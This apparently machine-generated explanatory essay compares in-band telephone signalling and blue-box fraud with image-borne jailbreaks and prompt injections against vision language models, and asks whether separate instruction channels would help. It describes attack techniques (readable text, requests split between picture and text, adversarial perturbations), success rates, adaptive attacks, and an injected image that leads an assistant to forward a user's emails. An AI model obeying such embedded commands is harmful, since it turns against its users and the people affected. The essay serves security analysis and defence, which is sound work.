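# In-band telephone signalling and image-borne jailbreaks: would separate instruction and data channels protect vision language models?

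## How vision language models read images, and what an image-borne attack is

A vision language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and responds with text or actions. An image can contain a command that the model may follow, much as telephone exchanges once responded to control tones whistled by callers. Telephone companies fixed this by moving control signals to a separate channel that callers could not reach. The question is whether the same fix would protect VLMs.

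In-band signalling means sending control signals over the same channel that carries users' content, while out-of-band signalling means sending them over a channel that users' content cannot enter. Following a picture from upload to answer helps us judge whether a VLM has, or could have, an out-of-band channel.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user uploads a 448-by-448-pixel photograph of a shop door and asks when the shop opens. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), the technical report on an open model from Meta, gives enough figures to trace what happens next.

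The software cuts the photograph into 32 rows of 32 square patches, or 1,024 in all. Each patch measures 14 by 14 pixels and at this stage is just 588 colour values. A vision encoder, which in Muse Glimmer is a neural network of about 1.8 billion parameters, turns every patch into an embedding, the list of numbers by which a model represents a piece of text or image internally. The encoder also relates the patches to one another, so the embedding of a patch on the shop's sign reflects the letters beside it. A further step merges each block of four neighbouring patches, leaving 256 embeddings, called visual tokens, that each represent a square of 28 by 28 pixels.

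The language model cannot use the encoder's output format directly, so a projector, a small network between the two, maps each visual token to a list of 6,656 numbers, the length that Muse Glimmer's language model uses for words. A tokenizer splits the user's question into tokens (words or fragments of words) from a fixed vocabulary of 202,048, and the model looks up a stored embedding for each, also 6,656 numbers long.

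Then the software joins the two. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, a study of what visual tokens encode, write the result as a single sequence:

x = [p₁, …, pₘ, e₁, …, eₙ]

The p's are the projected visual tokens and the e's are the text embeddings. For the shop door, m is 256 and n is perhaps ten.

The language model passes this sequence through a stack of layers (52 in Muse Glimmer), and in each layer an operation called attention mixes the entries. For every entry, the layer computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. It scores how well the query of entry i matches the key of every earlier entry j, turns the scores into weights wᵢⱼ that add up to one, and computes the weighted sum Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ of the values. If the query for "opens" matches the keys of the patches that show the opening hours, information from those patches flows into the model's representation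 of the word. After the last layer, the model produces the answer one token at a time.

According to Anthropic's developer guide *Vision*, Claude converts an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels into 1,296 visual tokens, and the newer Claude models use at most 4,784 per image. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models also merge four visual features into one token, but they bring in the image more than once, feeding features from three depths of the encoder directly into the first three layers of the language model.

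A small projector is enough to make a picture usable by a model that learned from text. To investigate why, Krojer and colleagues compared visual tokens with the representations of words in a corpus of about three million captions. Averaged over 15 models, 68% of visual tokens were close to words that described their patch of the image, as judged by another AI model. The figure was only 32% when the tokens were compared with the plain stored embeddings of the vocabulary. So a visual token resembles a word that the model has already partly processed in the context of a sentence.

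Krojer and colleagues also gave one model a picture of written text, and the nearest neighbours were exactly the words in the picture. A word in a picture and the same word typed can evidently end up close together inside a model. This is a single example, though, and in two of the larger models in the study only about a third of the visual tokens were interpretable. The study did not test whether the resemblance affects what a model does.

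There is less doubt that VLMs can read text in images, since developers train them to do it. The Qwen team prepared about 30 million images just to teach text recognition, and OpenAI's developer guide, *Images and vision*, lists understanding text in images among its models' abilities.

### Two ways of joining pictures to text

The design above is the usual one. In *CASA*, Böhle, Royer and colleagues (2025) call it token insertion and note that it applies the same attention weights to image and text tokens "without distinction". In *A failure of Imagination*, Singh, He and Linzen (2026) likewise describe Qwen 2.5 VL as treating vision features the same as text token embeddings.

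The main alternative is cross-attention, which Flamingo, an early large VLM, made popular. As *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes it, the language model keeps a sequence of text only, and the image features stay outside it. Some layers contain an extra attention module that compares queries from the text with keys from the image. In the version that Böhle and colleagues study, the layer then adds up two results:

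new text state = attention over the text + attention over the image

The image tokens are not part of the text sequence, and the language model does not update them from layer to layer. Text after an image attends only to the most recent image.

This design separates inputs by medium, while a control channel has to separate them by authority, so the two differ even though they look much alike on a wiring diagram. Information drawn from the image enters the same running state from which the model writes its answer. If a picture contains a written command, the extra module, which is built to pass on image content, can pass on the command as readily as it passes on opening hours.

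There is little sign that the field is moving towards stricter separation. Böhle and colleagues, who were interested in memory and speed, trained plain cross-attention and token insertion in the same way and found their results within a few percent of each other on most benchmarks, so using cross-attention sacrifices little ability. Most leading models still use insertion. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes a shift towards "native" models, which build the media into one core architecture. Some of these keep explicit boundaries between media, while others put everything into one embedding space from the start. *PACE* (2026) presents a model of the second kind, which has no vision encoder. A light first layer turns patches of 32 by 32 pixels into tokens, and a single network processes them together with the text, "eliminating the modality boundary entirely".

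### Where the origin of a picture drops out

A developer who uses Anthropic's service sends each picture in a block labelled "image" and each piece of text in a block labelled "text". A screenshot returned by a tool sits inside a further block that marks it as the tool's result. The application therefore starts with an exact record of which bytes are a picture and how they arrived.

The model keeps some of that record, since visual tokens occupy known positions in the sequence and many models place a special marker after an image. But attention weights depend on how well queries match keys, and no step of the calculation prevents a vector that came from an image from influencing the answer the way an instruction does.

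Developers mostly use training to teach a model which instructions to follow. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave, which ranks the sources of instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that each instruction has a level of authority and that the model "is instructed to prioritize" accordingly. Under the first version of the Model Spec, from 2024, the model should by default treat instructions inside multimodal data, such as pictures, as information rather than as instructions to follow, according to a passage quoted in the essay *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. This is the right rule for a picture from a stranger, but it works only if the model has learned to follow it, whereas a telephone exchange with no wire from the caller to the control equipment doesn't depend on anyone following a rule.

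The label "image" is also coarse, because it identifies the medium when a defender wants to know who wrote the words. A screenshot of a web page may show the user's half-finished message, the site's own text and a stranger's comment, all of which reach the model as one grid of patches. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude receives none of an image file's metadata, so metadata can't help it tell these sources apart.

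### Who attacks whom

Two sorts of attack exploit this arrangement, and people often run them together.

A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to produce what it was trained to refuse. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs*, a survey of such attacks by Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), traces the word to removing the manufacturer's restrictions from an iPhone, first done in 2007. The attacker is the user, and the target is the restrictions that the developer set. Anyone later harmed by the forbidden output is outside the conversation.

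A prompt injection is a command hidden in content from a third party, which the model obeys as if its user or operator had given it. Here the user is the victim. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page, a picture on the page contains an instruction to forward the user's emails, and the assistant forwards them. The command may be one the assistant should follow when its user gives it, but in this case it came from a third party.

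The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) requires the model to obey users and developers unless an instruction falls into certain categories that call for refusal. A jailbreak gets the model to follow an instruction that it should refuse under these exceptions. A prompt injection instead makes an outsider's instruction appear to come from someone the model should obey. This difference matters a great deal for what a separate channel could achieve.

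Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) make the same distinction in their survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, which sorts attacks by the attacker's main goal. Of the 65 works they tabulate, 21 are about getting past safety rules and 14 are about taking control of which instructions the model follows. Most of the others are about making the model describe its input wrongly or corrupting its training. Fifty-eight of the 65 involve images or video. Jain and colleagues suggest that jailbreakers turn to pictures partly because safety training is commonly strongest for text. They also warn that the goals overlap. A picture that makes a model abandon its safety rules is a jailbreak when the user uploads it and part of an injection when a stranger plants it on a page.

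### Three kinds of image-borne attack

An image-borne attack is a jailbreak or prompt injection that relies on something in an image to work. Jain and colleagues sort attacks by goal, and Chen and colleagues sort visual jailbreaks by technique. For a question about channels, sorting attacks by what in the image makes them work is more useful.

In the simplest kind of attack, the picture contains **readable text**, a command or forbidden request that both a person and the model can read. Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar (2026), in *Seeing Through Conflicts*, measured how often Qwen3-VL models comply with harmful requests that arrive this way. Before any extra training or safety prompt, the 4-billion-parameter version complied fully in 28% of cases and the 8-billion-parameter version in 4.2%. Readable text works equally well for prompt injection, since a stranger needs only a place to display it.

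The second kind is a **forbidden request divided between picture and text**. Each half can look harmless alone, and the meaning appears only when the model combines them. A filter that checks the text and the picture separately can therefore pass both. In the same tests, the smaller model complied fully with 29% of divided requests and the larger with 13.2%, so the larger model's advantage was much narrower here. Dividing a request requires control of both the picture and the accompanying text. This is mainly a form of jailbreak, because a user controls both, while a stranger with a picture on a web page usually does not.

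An **adversarial perturbation** contains no readable text at all. It is a small computed change to an image's pixels that alters a model's behaviour. Jain and colleagues give the standard definition. The attacker replaces an image X with X + δ, where the change δ has to satisfy

‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

for some small budget ε. The subscript p fixes how one measures the size of the change. With p = ∞, for example, no single pixel value may move by more than ε. To a person the photograph can look the same as before, and software that searches pictures for words finds none.

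Images can be altered more subtly than text. A typed token must be one of the 202,048 entries in Muse Glimmer's vocabulary, so it can't be changed slightly. Pixel values can shift by tiny amounts, which moves the visual tokens to points in the embedding space that no typed word occupies. Researchers have known for over a decade that small changes of this sort can fool image classifiers, and vision encoders inherit this weakness. In work that Jain and colleagues review, one team used altered images to make models call tools that the user had not asked for, and another found that a single image could jailbreak a large population of connected AI agents. Altered images can therefore carry both jailbreaks and prompt injections.

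### How researchers score attacks

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test attacks that produce the behaviour they aim for. Readers can seldom compare rates from different studies without checking how each team counted.

Sansoterra and colleagues report the choices behind their success rates. Another AI model scores each response from 1, a safe refusal, to 5, full compliance with the harmful request. Only a 5 counts as a success, so a response that gives away half of what the attacker wanted counts as a failure. The success rate also depends on the number of tries. On divided requests, the rate against the untrained 8-billion-parameter model rises from 13.2% with one try to 38.6% when an attack counts as successful if any of three tries works. Three independent tries at 13.2% each would give about 35%, which is close to the observed rate. With readable text, allowing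 three tries raises the rate only from 4.2% to 4.4%, apparently because the same few pictures get through each time.

The success rate also depends on which attacks are counted. On a harder set, where the model has to decode the request before it can act on it, the same model failed to decode 21% of cases. Sansoterra and colleagues exclude those cases and report a success rate of 24.3%. Counting them as failed attacks would give about 19%. Either figure is defensible, because a model that never understood a request has not shown that it would refuse it, but the attack still failed.

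Developers now publish such rates alongside capability scores. *Muse Glimmer 30B* lists 28.4% on a version of AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection against tool-using agents, and gives 25.6% and 40.3% for two competing models. These figures are labelled "ASR@5", which by convention means that an attack gets five tries, so they are not comparable with single-try rates.

These numbers also depend on how hard the attacker tried. An adaptive attack is a test attack designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Without one, a defender learns only how well the defence stops attacks designed without that knowledge, and real attackers will soon acquire it. Adaptiveness is separate from access to the model, which Jain and colleagues grade in three levels. White-box attackers have the model's full internals, grey-box attackers have some component such as the vision encoder, and black-box attackers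 can only send inputs and read outputs. Of the 65 works in their table, 16 assume white-box access, 4 grey-box and 36 black-box, with the rest mixed. An attacker at any level can be adaptive, but only by designing the image to get round the defence, such as a filter in front of the model. A low success rate for a fixed collection of older attacks is best read as a lower bound on what a determined attacker would achieve.

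## Control tones in the telephone voice channel: how they worked, were imitated and were replaced

From the 1950s, the American telephone network also had control equipment that handled accidental misuse well but failed against deliberate misuse. The Bell System, the group of companies under AT&T that ran most of the network, measured how often ordinary calls set off this equipment by mistake and designed it to keep the number low, but callers began producing the control signals on purpose. Writers on computer security, including Bruce Schneier, now use this history in arguments about language models, so it helps to know what the move to a separate channel stopped, how long it took and why AT&T paid for it.

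### Why the signals shared the voice band

A long-distance call in the 1950s ran over one or more trunks, the circuits between exchanges. Equipment at one end of each trunk had to signal to the other end when a call started, which number the caller wanted and when the call ended. On short lines it did this by switching a direct current on and off. That method needed a continuous metal path, which many long trunks lacked because they ran over carrier systems. These systems let several conversations share a line by shifting them to different frequencies.

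*In-Band Single-Frequency Signaling* (Weaver and Newell, 1954) describes Bell's solution of sending signals as a tone within the frequency band that carries speech. The main advantage was that the tone worked on any line fit for conversation, whatever its type or length. It used no extra bandwidth and required no changes to the line or signalling equipment at intermediate points. Sharing the channel also seemed to have few drawbacks, since most calls never needed to carry speech and signals at the same time.

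Bell already had out-of-band signalling. Two of its carrier systems, N1 and O1, sent control tones at 3,700 hertz (Hz), just outside the voice band, and another arrangement sent the signals on a separate telegraph channel. According to Weaver and Newell, one advantage of out-of-band signalling was that a busy line could return both a flashing signal for the operator and an audible tone, while in-band signalling could return only one. But the 3,700 Hz tones were built into particular carrier terminals, and the telegraph method needed an additional channel. Bell was planning for operators, and eventually customers, to dial any telephone in the country, so it preferred in-band signalling, which would work on every line, and kept the other methods for shorter trunks.

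The in-band system used just two conditions in each direction, tone on and tone off. A steady tone marked an idle trunk and held relays (electrically operated switches) in position at the far end. Removing the tone released the relays and started a call. Seen from the calling end, the whole code was short:

| Event on the trunk | Tone from the calling end |
|---|---|
| Trunk idle | On |
| Call begins | Off |
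| Dialling | Short bursts, one for each dial pulse |
| Conversation | Off |
| Signal to a distant operator during a call | One short burst |
| Call ends | On |

A faster method, multifrequency signalling, often replaced the dial pulses. It represented each digit with a pair of tones, also in the voice band. The single tone still marked the trunk as idle or busy.

The code kept the line free of tones while people talked, so speech and signalling could share it. This also meant the receiver stayed connected to the voice path throughout the conversation to detect the tone that marked the end of the call. A sound in the conversation that was close enough to that tone would also trigger the receiver.

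### Guarding against accident

Talk-off occurs when ordinary speech or noise accidentally triggers telephone control equipment. Weaver and Newell call it signal imitation and describe several precautions against it. The main one, "guard action", compared the energy at the signalling frequency with the energy in the rest of the voice band.

The receiver passed the incoming sound through two circuits. One responded to a narrow band around the signalling frequency and produced a voltage V₁. The other responded to nearly everything else in the voice band and produced an opposing voltage V₂. In simplified form, the relay operated only when

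V₁ − V₂ > V₀ for at least a time T

where V₀ is a fixed threshold. Speech usually spreads its energy over many frequencies, so V₂ is large and cancels V₁. A pure tone produces almost no V₂ and gets through. In the receivers that Weaver and Newell used for their tests, T was 50 milliseconds.

Real signals also had to pass the test, which limited how strict engineers could make it. Line noise fed the guard circuit just as speech did, so a very strong guard would have blocked genuine tones on a noisy line. A very narrow signalling band would have missed tones whose frequency had drifted, and a long T would have missed dial pulses, which could be as short as 30 milliseconds. Weaver and Newell settled on a guard 6 to 10 decibels stronger than the signal response, a factor of about two to three in voltage.

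They also had to choose the frequency, so they ran an experiment. They built receivers that were as alike as possible except for their tuning, at 800, 1,350, 1,800, 2,400 and 2,600 Hz, and connected them in New York to working trunks to Boston, Toronto, Buffalo, Pittsburgh, Washington and Miami. They counted false signals over about 20,000 calls (about 9,000 for the 800 Hz receiver). The number of false signals per hundred calls fell steeply as the frequency rose, and the city at the other end made no detectable difference. Bell therefore used the highest frequency that a line could carry reliably, which was 2,600 Hz on most lines and 1,600 Hz on some.

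At the lower frequency, 1,600 Hz, a simple guard receiver produced too many false signals, so the engineers strengthened the guard during conversation, made the receiver less sensitive and required a tone to last at least 100 milliseconds. These changes were expensive and required complicated timing circuits. The 2,600 Hz unit was half the size and cost less than half as much.

At 2,600 Hz, one vowel, the long "e" in "feet", caused more than 90% of the false signals due to speech. A sustained "e" can have a strong high-frequency component and very little energy between 500 and 2,000 Hz, where the guard was effective. In another series of observations with 2,600 Hz receivers, Weaver and Newell tried to identify the source of all 69 false signals. They traced 48 to speech, 10 to disturbances in the circuit itself, 2 to an adult whistling and 1 to a spurt of tone, and were uncertain about the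 other 8.

The count of two whistles in 69 reflects how seldom people happened to whistle at the right pitch during a long-distance call, not how easily someone could do it deliberately. The paper treats imitation as an accident throughout. Guard action did not help against a deliberate caller. A steady whistle or an electronic oscillator at 2,600 Hz has hardly any energy elsewhere in the band, so V₂ stays near zero and the sound passes more reliably than any vowel. Stricter settings would have further reduced the errors caused by speech but would not have blocked a good copy of the tone, because an exact copy passes any test that the company's own tone passes.

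Bell had built a good tone detector, but it later needed to identify who was sending the tones, and the sound on the line did not contain that information. In the terms now used for VLMs, Weaver and Newell had measured a failure rate with no adaptive attacker, and that rate could stay very low even when such an attacker could easily defeat the system.

### Imitation on purpose

In November 1960 the *Bell System Technical Journal* published "Signaling Systems for Control of Telephone Switching", which described how exchanges passed signals to one another. Lapsley (2013) reports in *Phreaking out ma bell* that less than a week after the issue came out, an 18-year-old student named Ralph Barclay noticed it in the engineering library at Washington State University. According to Washington State Magazine, he saw that a 2,600 Hz tone would reset a remote switch, and within weeks he had a working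 oscillator with a rotary dial. It was unreliable because AT&T was converting to multifrequency signalling. Over the following months he built a better one, with keys from an adding machine, in a metal case painted blue.

A blue box is a device that imitated the telephone network's internal control tones. One of these tones made the distant exchange treat the trunk as free and accept a new call, while the local exchange, which did the billing, still registered the original call. Users chose a free or very cheap number for that original call (Flory, 1990, *The great blue box phone frauds*). The saving was considerable, since ten minutes from Miami to Denver cost $5.90 in the mid-1950s, or about $48 in prices at the time of the article, according to Lapsley's calculation cited in Washington State Magazine.

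Most people first heard of blue boxes in October 1971, when *Esquire* published Ron Rosenbaum's article "Secrets of the Little Blue Box". It featured John Draper, known as Captain Crunch after a toy whistle from a cereal packet that sounded close to 2,600 Hz. In a passage that TechRadar quotes, Draper says he had no interest in free calls and wanted to learn about the phone company's computers. Steve Wozniak and Steve Jobs, who later founded Apple, also built and sold blue boxes. Also in October 1971, Orth's newspaper article *For Whom Ma Bell Tolls Not* correctly traced the flaw to control signals that "come over the same circuit we speak on".

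A builder whom Rosenbaum's article calls Gilbertson gives another explanation. In Slate's reprint, *Secrets of the Little Blue Box* (2011), he says that the company made "one big mistake" by letting a technical journal print the frequencies, and that he built a working box perhaps twelve hours after reading them. Publication made boxes easier to build, but it can hardly have been the root of the problem, because the tones were audible on the line and some people found 2,600 Hz by whistling. Washington State Magazine dates the first known intruder to the mid-1950s, several years before the article that Barclay read. Secrecy would have given Bell more time, but the voice channel would still have accepted control tones.

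Until it could replace the tones, AT&T had to rely on detection, filtering and prosecution. Exchange equipment sent a ten-digit number in about a second and a half, and someone pressing buttons took longer, so a monitor could in principle pick out hand-keyed calls by their timing. Attackers could avoid this check by using a box that stored the number and sent it at machine speed. TechRadar says Draper's box automatically, and much more precisely, sent the commands that other users had to key in by hand.

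Filtering removed the signalling frequency from a caller's speech before it reached a trunk. Bell's receivers already contained a related filter, which stopped a tone on one trunk from continuing into the next. Weaver and Newell report that a short spurt of tone still got through before a relay could switch the filter in, so the engineers had to make the control relay slow enough not to respond to it. A permanent filter on the caller's side has no such delay, but it removes a band of frequencies from everyone's speech, and a company has to install it wherever callers can reach a trunk that responds to tones.

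Prosecution dealt with individuals afterwards. The authorities arrested Barclay at the end of the following summer and charged him with bookmaking, possibly because a friend who often used the telephone talked a lot about horses. They reduced the charge to making a call without paying for it, and the judge gave him a suspended sentence. Barclay stopped, but blue boxes spread. *Some Historical Documents*, Exploding the Phone's list of sources for Lapsley's book on the subject, includes a front-page *Wall Street Journal* story from January 1976 about blue boxes spreading to well-off people.

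### A separate network for signals

Common-channel signalling sends telephone control messages between exchanges on dedicated data links. Bell's version, Common Channel Interoffice Signaling (CCIS), went into service in May 1976 between exchanges in Madison, Wisconsin, and Chicago, according to Ritchie and Menard's *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling* (*Bell System Technical Journal*, 1978).

Dahlbom and Ryan describe how CCIS worked in a companion paper in the same issue. Dahlbom had also co-written the 1960 article that Barclay found in the library. Under CCIS, a computer in each exchange sent messages over a data link at 2,400 bits per second. The basic unit was 28 bits long, with 20 bits for information and 8 for detecting errors. Every twelfth unit acknowledged a block sent from the other end and identified any units that had arrived damaged, so that the sender could repeat them. A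 13-bit label identified the trunk a message referred to, so one link could control up to 8,192 trunks.

To set up a call, the first exchange sent the second a message containing the label of the chosen trunk, routing information and the digits of the number. The second exchange acted on the message and connected the trunk. The trunk carried only the conversation, and the equipment on it no longer responded to a 2,600 Hz tone, so a caller who played one had no effect on the connection.

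Separate signalling was much older than the blue box. Dahlbom and Ryan describe a mechanical system that put the signals for 30 trunks on a single telegraph circuit. Bell put eight of these systems into a commercial trial in 1922, and they served 240 trunks between New York and Philadelphia through the 1940s. Few other routes had enough trunks to justify the equipment, and the moving parts were expensive to maintain. Bell had thus tried separate signalling, and found it too expensive for most of the network, before it adopted tones in the voice band.

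Flory calls CCIS the permanent solution to the blue box problem and says that Bell had rejected it in the 1950s as too expensive and difficult. Ritchie and Menard give a similar account from inside Bell. Engineers had known the weaknesses of tone signalling for years, but the tones suited electromechanical exchanges, and the company had invested heavily in both. This changed in the early 1960s, when it became clear that electronic exchanges would eventually take over. Their processors could exchange data directly, and slow tones would have held them back.

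Fraud was only a small part of the case. Ritchie and Menard list four limitations of the old method:

- It was slow. Signalling took one to two seconds per link, and a call over several links could take 10 to 20 seconds to connect.
- It could convey little beyond the number and the state of the trunk, which ruled out many new services.
- It was open to interference and fraud, because the signals used the customers' own circuits.
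- It required complex equipment at both ends of every voice channel.

Fraud makes up half of the third item. The benefits they promise next are mostly commercial, such as connecting long-distance calls in about two seconds, handling credit-card and collect calls automatically, and showing a distant exchange the caller's number. Blue boxes no doubt strengthened the case for CCIS, but it was not primarily a security measure. Bell separated the channels when a new generation of equipment made separation affordable and profitable. The telephone precedent therefore doesn't support expecting AI developers to separate instruction and data channels for security alone.

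Early proposals moved only the signals that start and end calls to a common channel and left the digits on the individual trunks. This would have removed the tone that blue boxes relied on, and the arrival of the digits would still have confirmed that the voice path worked. An international committee studying a new standard began with a similar compromise but later chose full separation.

Full separation meant that a call could now be set up on the data link even when the trunk assigned to it was not working, so CCIS exchanges had to check the voice path on every call. Usually, one exchange sent a 2,010 Hz tone down the trunk and the other looped it back. A few links also carried the signals for thousands of trunks. To guard against link failure, Bell installed the links in pairs and planned to load each to no more than half its capacity, so that either could take over the work of both.

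### How long the change took

AT&T's instructions to its own companies make more cautious claims about fraud than most later accounts. *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling Intertoll Signaling Links* (1978) states that CCIS eliminates talk-off, but says only that blue box fraud "is reduced" and that complete elimination "is possible with an all CCIS network".

Talk-off happens at random, so it falls in proportion as trunks are converted. Someone with a blue box can choose where to call and keep looking for routes that still use tones, so converting half the trunks need not halve the fraud. A similar pattern seems likely for any partial separation of instructions and data in a VLM, since an attacker would turn to whichever inputs still shared a channel with instructions.

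The conversion was slow. At the end of 1976 the Bell System had 183 large No. 4 crossbar exchanges, which formed the backbone of the long-distance network. All but 19 were of the type that could take CCIS, and Bell planned to convert about half of those, according to *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling*, an article by Crawford, Funk and colleagues (1978) on adapting these exchanges. Electronic exchanges would gradually replace the older ones. Ritchie and Menard expected CCIS to serve about 80% of the trunks between long-distance exchanges by 1985 and to start reaching local exchanges in the early 1980s. Even if this forecast was right, about a fifth of the long-distance trunks would still have used the old signals nine years after the first link opened.

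International calls were slower to move away from in-band signalling. In 1978 the standard for undersea cables and satellite circuits was still System No. 5, which used in-band tones of 2,400 and 2,600 Hz. Enthusiasts in Europe were still using home computers to imitate such tones in the early 1990s. Practical blue boxing ended about three decades after the studies of the early 1960s.

The American conversion to separate signalling began with CCIS and continued with its successor, Signalling System No. 7 (SS7), although short accounts often credit SS7 with ending the blue box. The international relative of CCIS was System No. 6, which an international standards committee approved in 1968 and finalised in 1972 after field trials. Ritchie and Menard call CCIS and System No. 6 almost identical.

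### The commands that callers still send

Telephone companies removed control signals from the voice channel on the trunks between exchanges, but not on the lines to customers. On an ordinary landline, pressing a key still sends a pair of tones to the local exchange over the wires that carry the voice, in the same range of frequencies. This in-band signalling has remained in use for decades without bringing back blue-box fraud.

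Keypad tone signalling survived because callers are entitled to give the commands it carries. Callers use the tones to request connections on their own accounts, and the local exchange determines whether to make each connection and what to charge. Playing keypad tones from a recording therefore only places a call that the caller could have dialled anyway. A blue box, by contrast, produced commands that only exchanges were supposed to send to one another, and the exchange at the far end carried them out without checking who had sent them or who would pay.

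The caller's digits still reach the separate channel. The local exchange reads the number, and an exchange further along puts the digits into the fields that the CCIS message format reserves for them. The caller determines the values in those fields but does not control the rest of the message, such as the trunk label or the code that identifies the message type. So an out-of-band channel can still depend on what a user wants. It is protected because the exchange writes the message, in a format that lets the caller contribute only a telephone number.

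This worked well for telephones because the network needs almost nothing from a caller except a number, and can carry the conversation that follows without interpreting it. A VLM has to interpret its users' words and pictures to be useful, which makes an equivalent of the ten digits much harder to find.

### Who can use the control channel

Callers could not reach the new channel, but telephone companies could. *Global Titles and Mobile Network Security* (2025), by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, describes SS7 as designed without security in mind, for operators "who were assumed to be trustworthy". Second- and third-generation (2G and 3G) mobile networks use it to connect calls, deliver text messages and keep track of customers who travel abroad. Someone with access to the international signalling network may be able to locate people through their phones, intercept their calls and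 messages, or disrupt a network. Intercepted messages have included login codes sent by text.

Much of this access came through leasing. Operators address SS7 messages with telephone numbers called Global Titles, and some operators rented theirs to other companies. Many of these companies ran legitimate services, such as sending appointment reminders. Others misused the Global Titles, and their messages appeared to foreign networks to come from an established British operator. Ofcom calls Global Titles based on UK numbers one of the most significant and persistent sources of malicious signalling in the world.

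Operators use firewalls to block suspicious signalling messages, but Ofcom explains that these can't solve the problem completely because some harmful activities use the same types of message as legitimate services. Blocking those types would also block the services. Attackers also spread their messages over several Global Titles on different networks to disguise their activity. Bell's engineers had a similar difficulty with 2,600 Hz, since a receiver can judge very little from a message's correct form about whether the sender has any right to send it.

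The United States was also warned about SS7, in a 2022 report commissioned by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. EPIC, a privacy organisation in Washington, obtained the report by suing the agency and released it in November 2026. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) quotes its finding of "major structural vulnerabilities" in American networks. Salt Typhoon, a suspected Chinese hacking group, broke into at least nine American telecommunications companies, but the evidence that SS7 was to blame is weaker in that case. A former official told Gallagher that the group used SS7 for some early reconnaissance, but that official and a second one said it did not get into the networks that way.

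The separation still blocks the blue box, since nobody gets into SS7 by playing sounds down a telephone line. The people who abuse SS7 have a connection to the control channel itself, usually one that somebody sold or lent them. A separate instruction channel for a VLM would likewise depend on who could write to it, whether an operator, a software supplier or someone using a stolen account.

Ofcom therefore restricted access. After an industry code of conduct failed to stop the abuse, Ofcom banned new leases of Global Titles on 22 April 2025 and gave existing leases a year to end, or 18 months in two special cases. British operators have said they will switch off their remaining 2G and 3G services by 2033 at the latest. They will still need their SS7 connections after that, because their customers will travel to countries whose networks depend on SS7.

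## The case that mixing instructions and data is the root fault

Bell's engineers spent years refining their tone detectors, but blue boxes kept working on each trunk until it stopped taking commands from the voice channel. Some security researchers see the same fault in language models, which receive instructions and data through one channel. They argue that filtering out attacks or training models to resist them is like refining the tone detectors, and that only a separate channel for instructions would remove the weakness.

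Bruce Schneier's essay *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) argues that AT&T could not end signalling tricks as a class while commands and voices travelled along the same path. Changing the tones, complicating them or trying to keep them secret might defeat only a particular trick. Schneier thinks language models have the same flaw. Developers can easily block an attack once someone has published it, but the supply of new attacks is endless while data and commands stay mixed. He includes attacks through images and videos. Someone might, for example, hold up a carefully worded sign to make a traffic camera's AI overlook a number plate. He doubts, however, that anyone can yet separate a language model's data from its commands.

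If mixing instructions and data is the root fault, defences that leave both in one stream should do well against known attacks and badly against adaptive ones. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) collects results that mostly fit this prediction. In the most striking of them, Nasr and other researchers tested twelve published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

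Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, one of its earlier models, give weaker support. In a test of adaptive prompt injection against coding agents, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Narisetty and colleagues say such a failure probability climbs towards certainty, which slightly overstates it. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed about 99% of the time, so some targets evidently resisted repeated attacks. Still, a defence that usually fails within a hundred attempts does not amount to a boundary.

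### SQL queries and executable memory

The telephone network is one of several precedents, and database queries are another. Many older programs built queries in SQL, a language for querying databases, by joining pieces of text. To look up a customer, a program inserted whatever name the visitor had typed into a fixed query. If the visitor typed a name followed by the right punctuation and another command, the database ran that command too.

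Programmers stopped this with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a query with a blank in it, and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the blank. The database treats whatever the visitor types as a value. Better recognition of malicious names played little part, and Narisetty and colleagues sum up the lesson as "detection lost and structure won". In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a blog post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C says that these attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites.

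Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection" because of this parallel. Programs that used GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, also joined a developer's instruction to a stranger's text and submitted the result as one prompt. Willison wanted to send the instruction and the data as separate parameters. A few days later, Willison (2022), in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, explained why even a very good filter would not be an adequate substitute. If a protection stops 99% of attacks, somebody will eventually find one that gets through, and anyone who can write a sentence can try. A developer also has to test again with each new version of the model.

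The parallel with SQL had a weak point from the beginning. A database has a parser that fixes the structure of a query and enforces it, but separating instructions from data in a model's interface achieves little if the model can still follow instructions in the data. A reader told Willison that one GPT-3 model already took "instruction" and "input" as separate parameters, and that injections in the input still worked. By April 2023, Willison thought "parameterized prompts" were extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the models available then. David C considers the comparison with SQL dangerous because it may lead developers to expect an equally complete fix.

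Computer memory is a closer match for the inside of a model. Most computers keep programs and data in the same memory. In a buffer overflow, an attacker supplies more data than the program has reserved space for, and the excess spills into memory that determines what the processor does next. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) compares prompt injection to attacks of this kind and concludes that defenders can't win an arms race without a clear boundary between code and data. *ASIDE* (2025), which proposes a way to mark data inside a model, starts from the same comparison.

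From 2003, processors could mark regions of memory as non-executable and block anything stored there from running, whatever it contained. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that defences against prompt injection have no equally firm boundary. They examined four widely used open-source agents and found that all four fed trusted and untrusted material into the same context. The agents' security guidance was also text for the model to read, so later text could override it.

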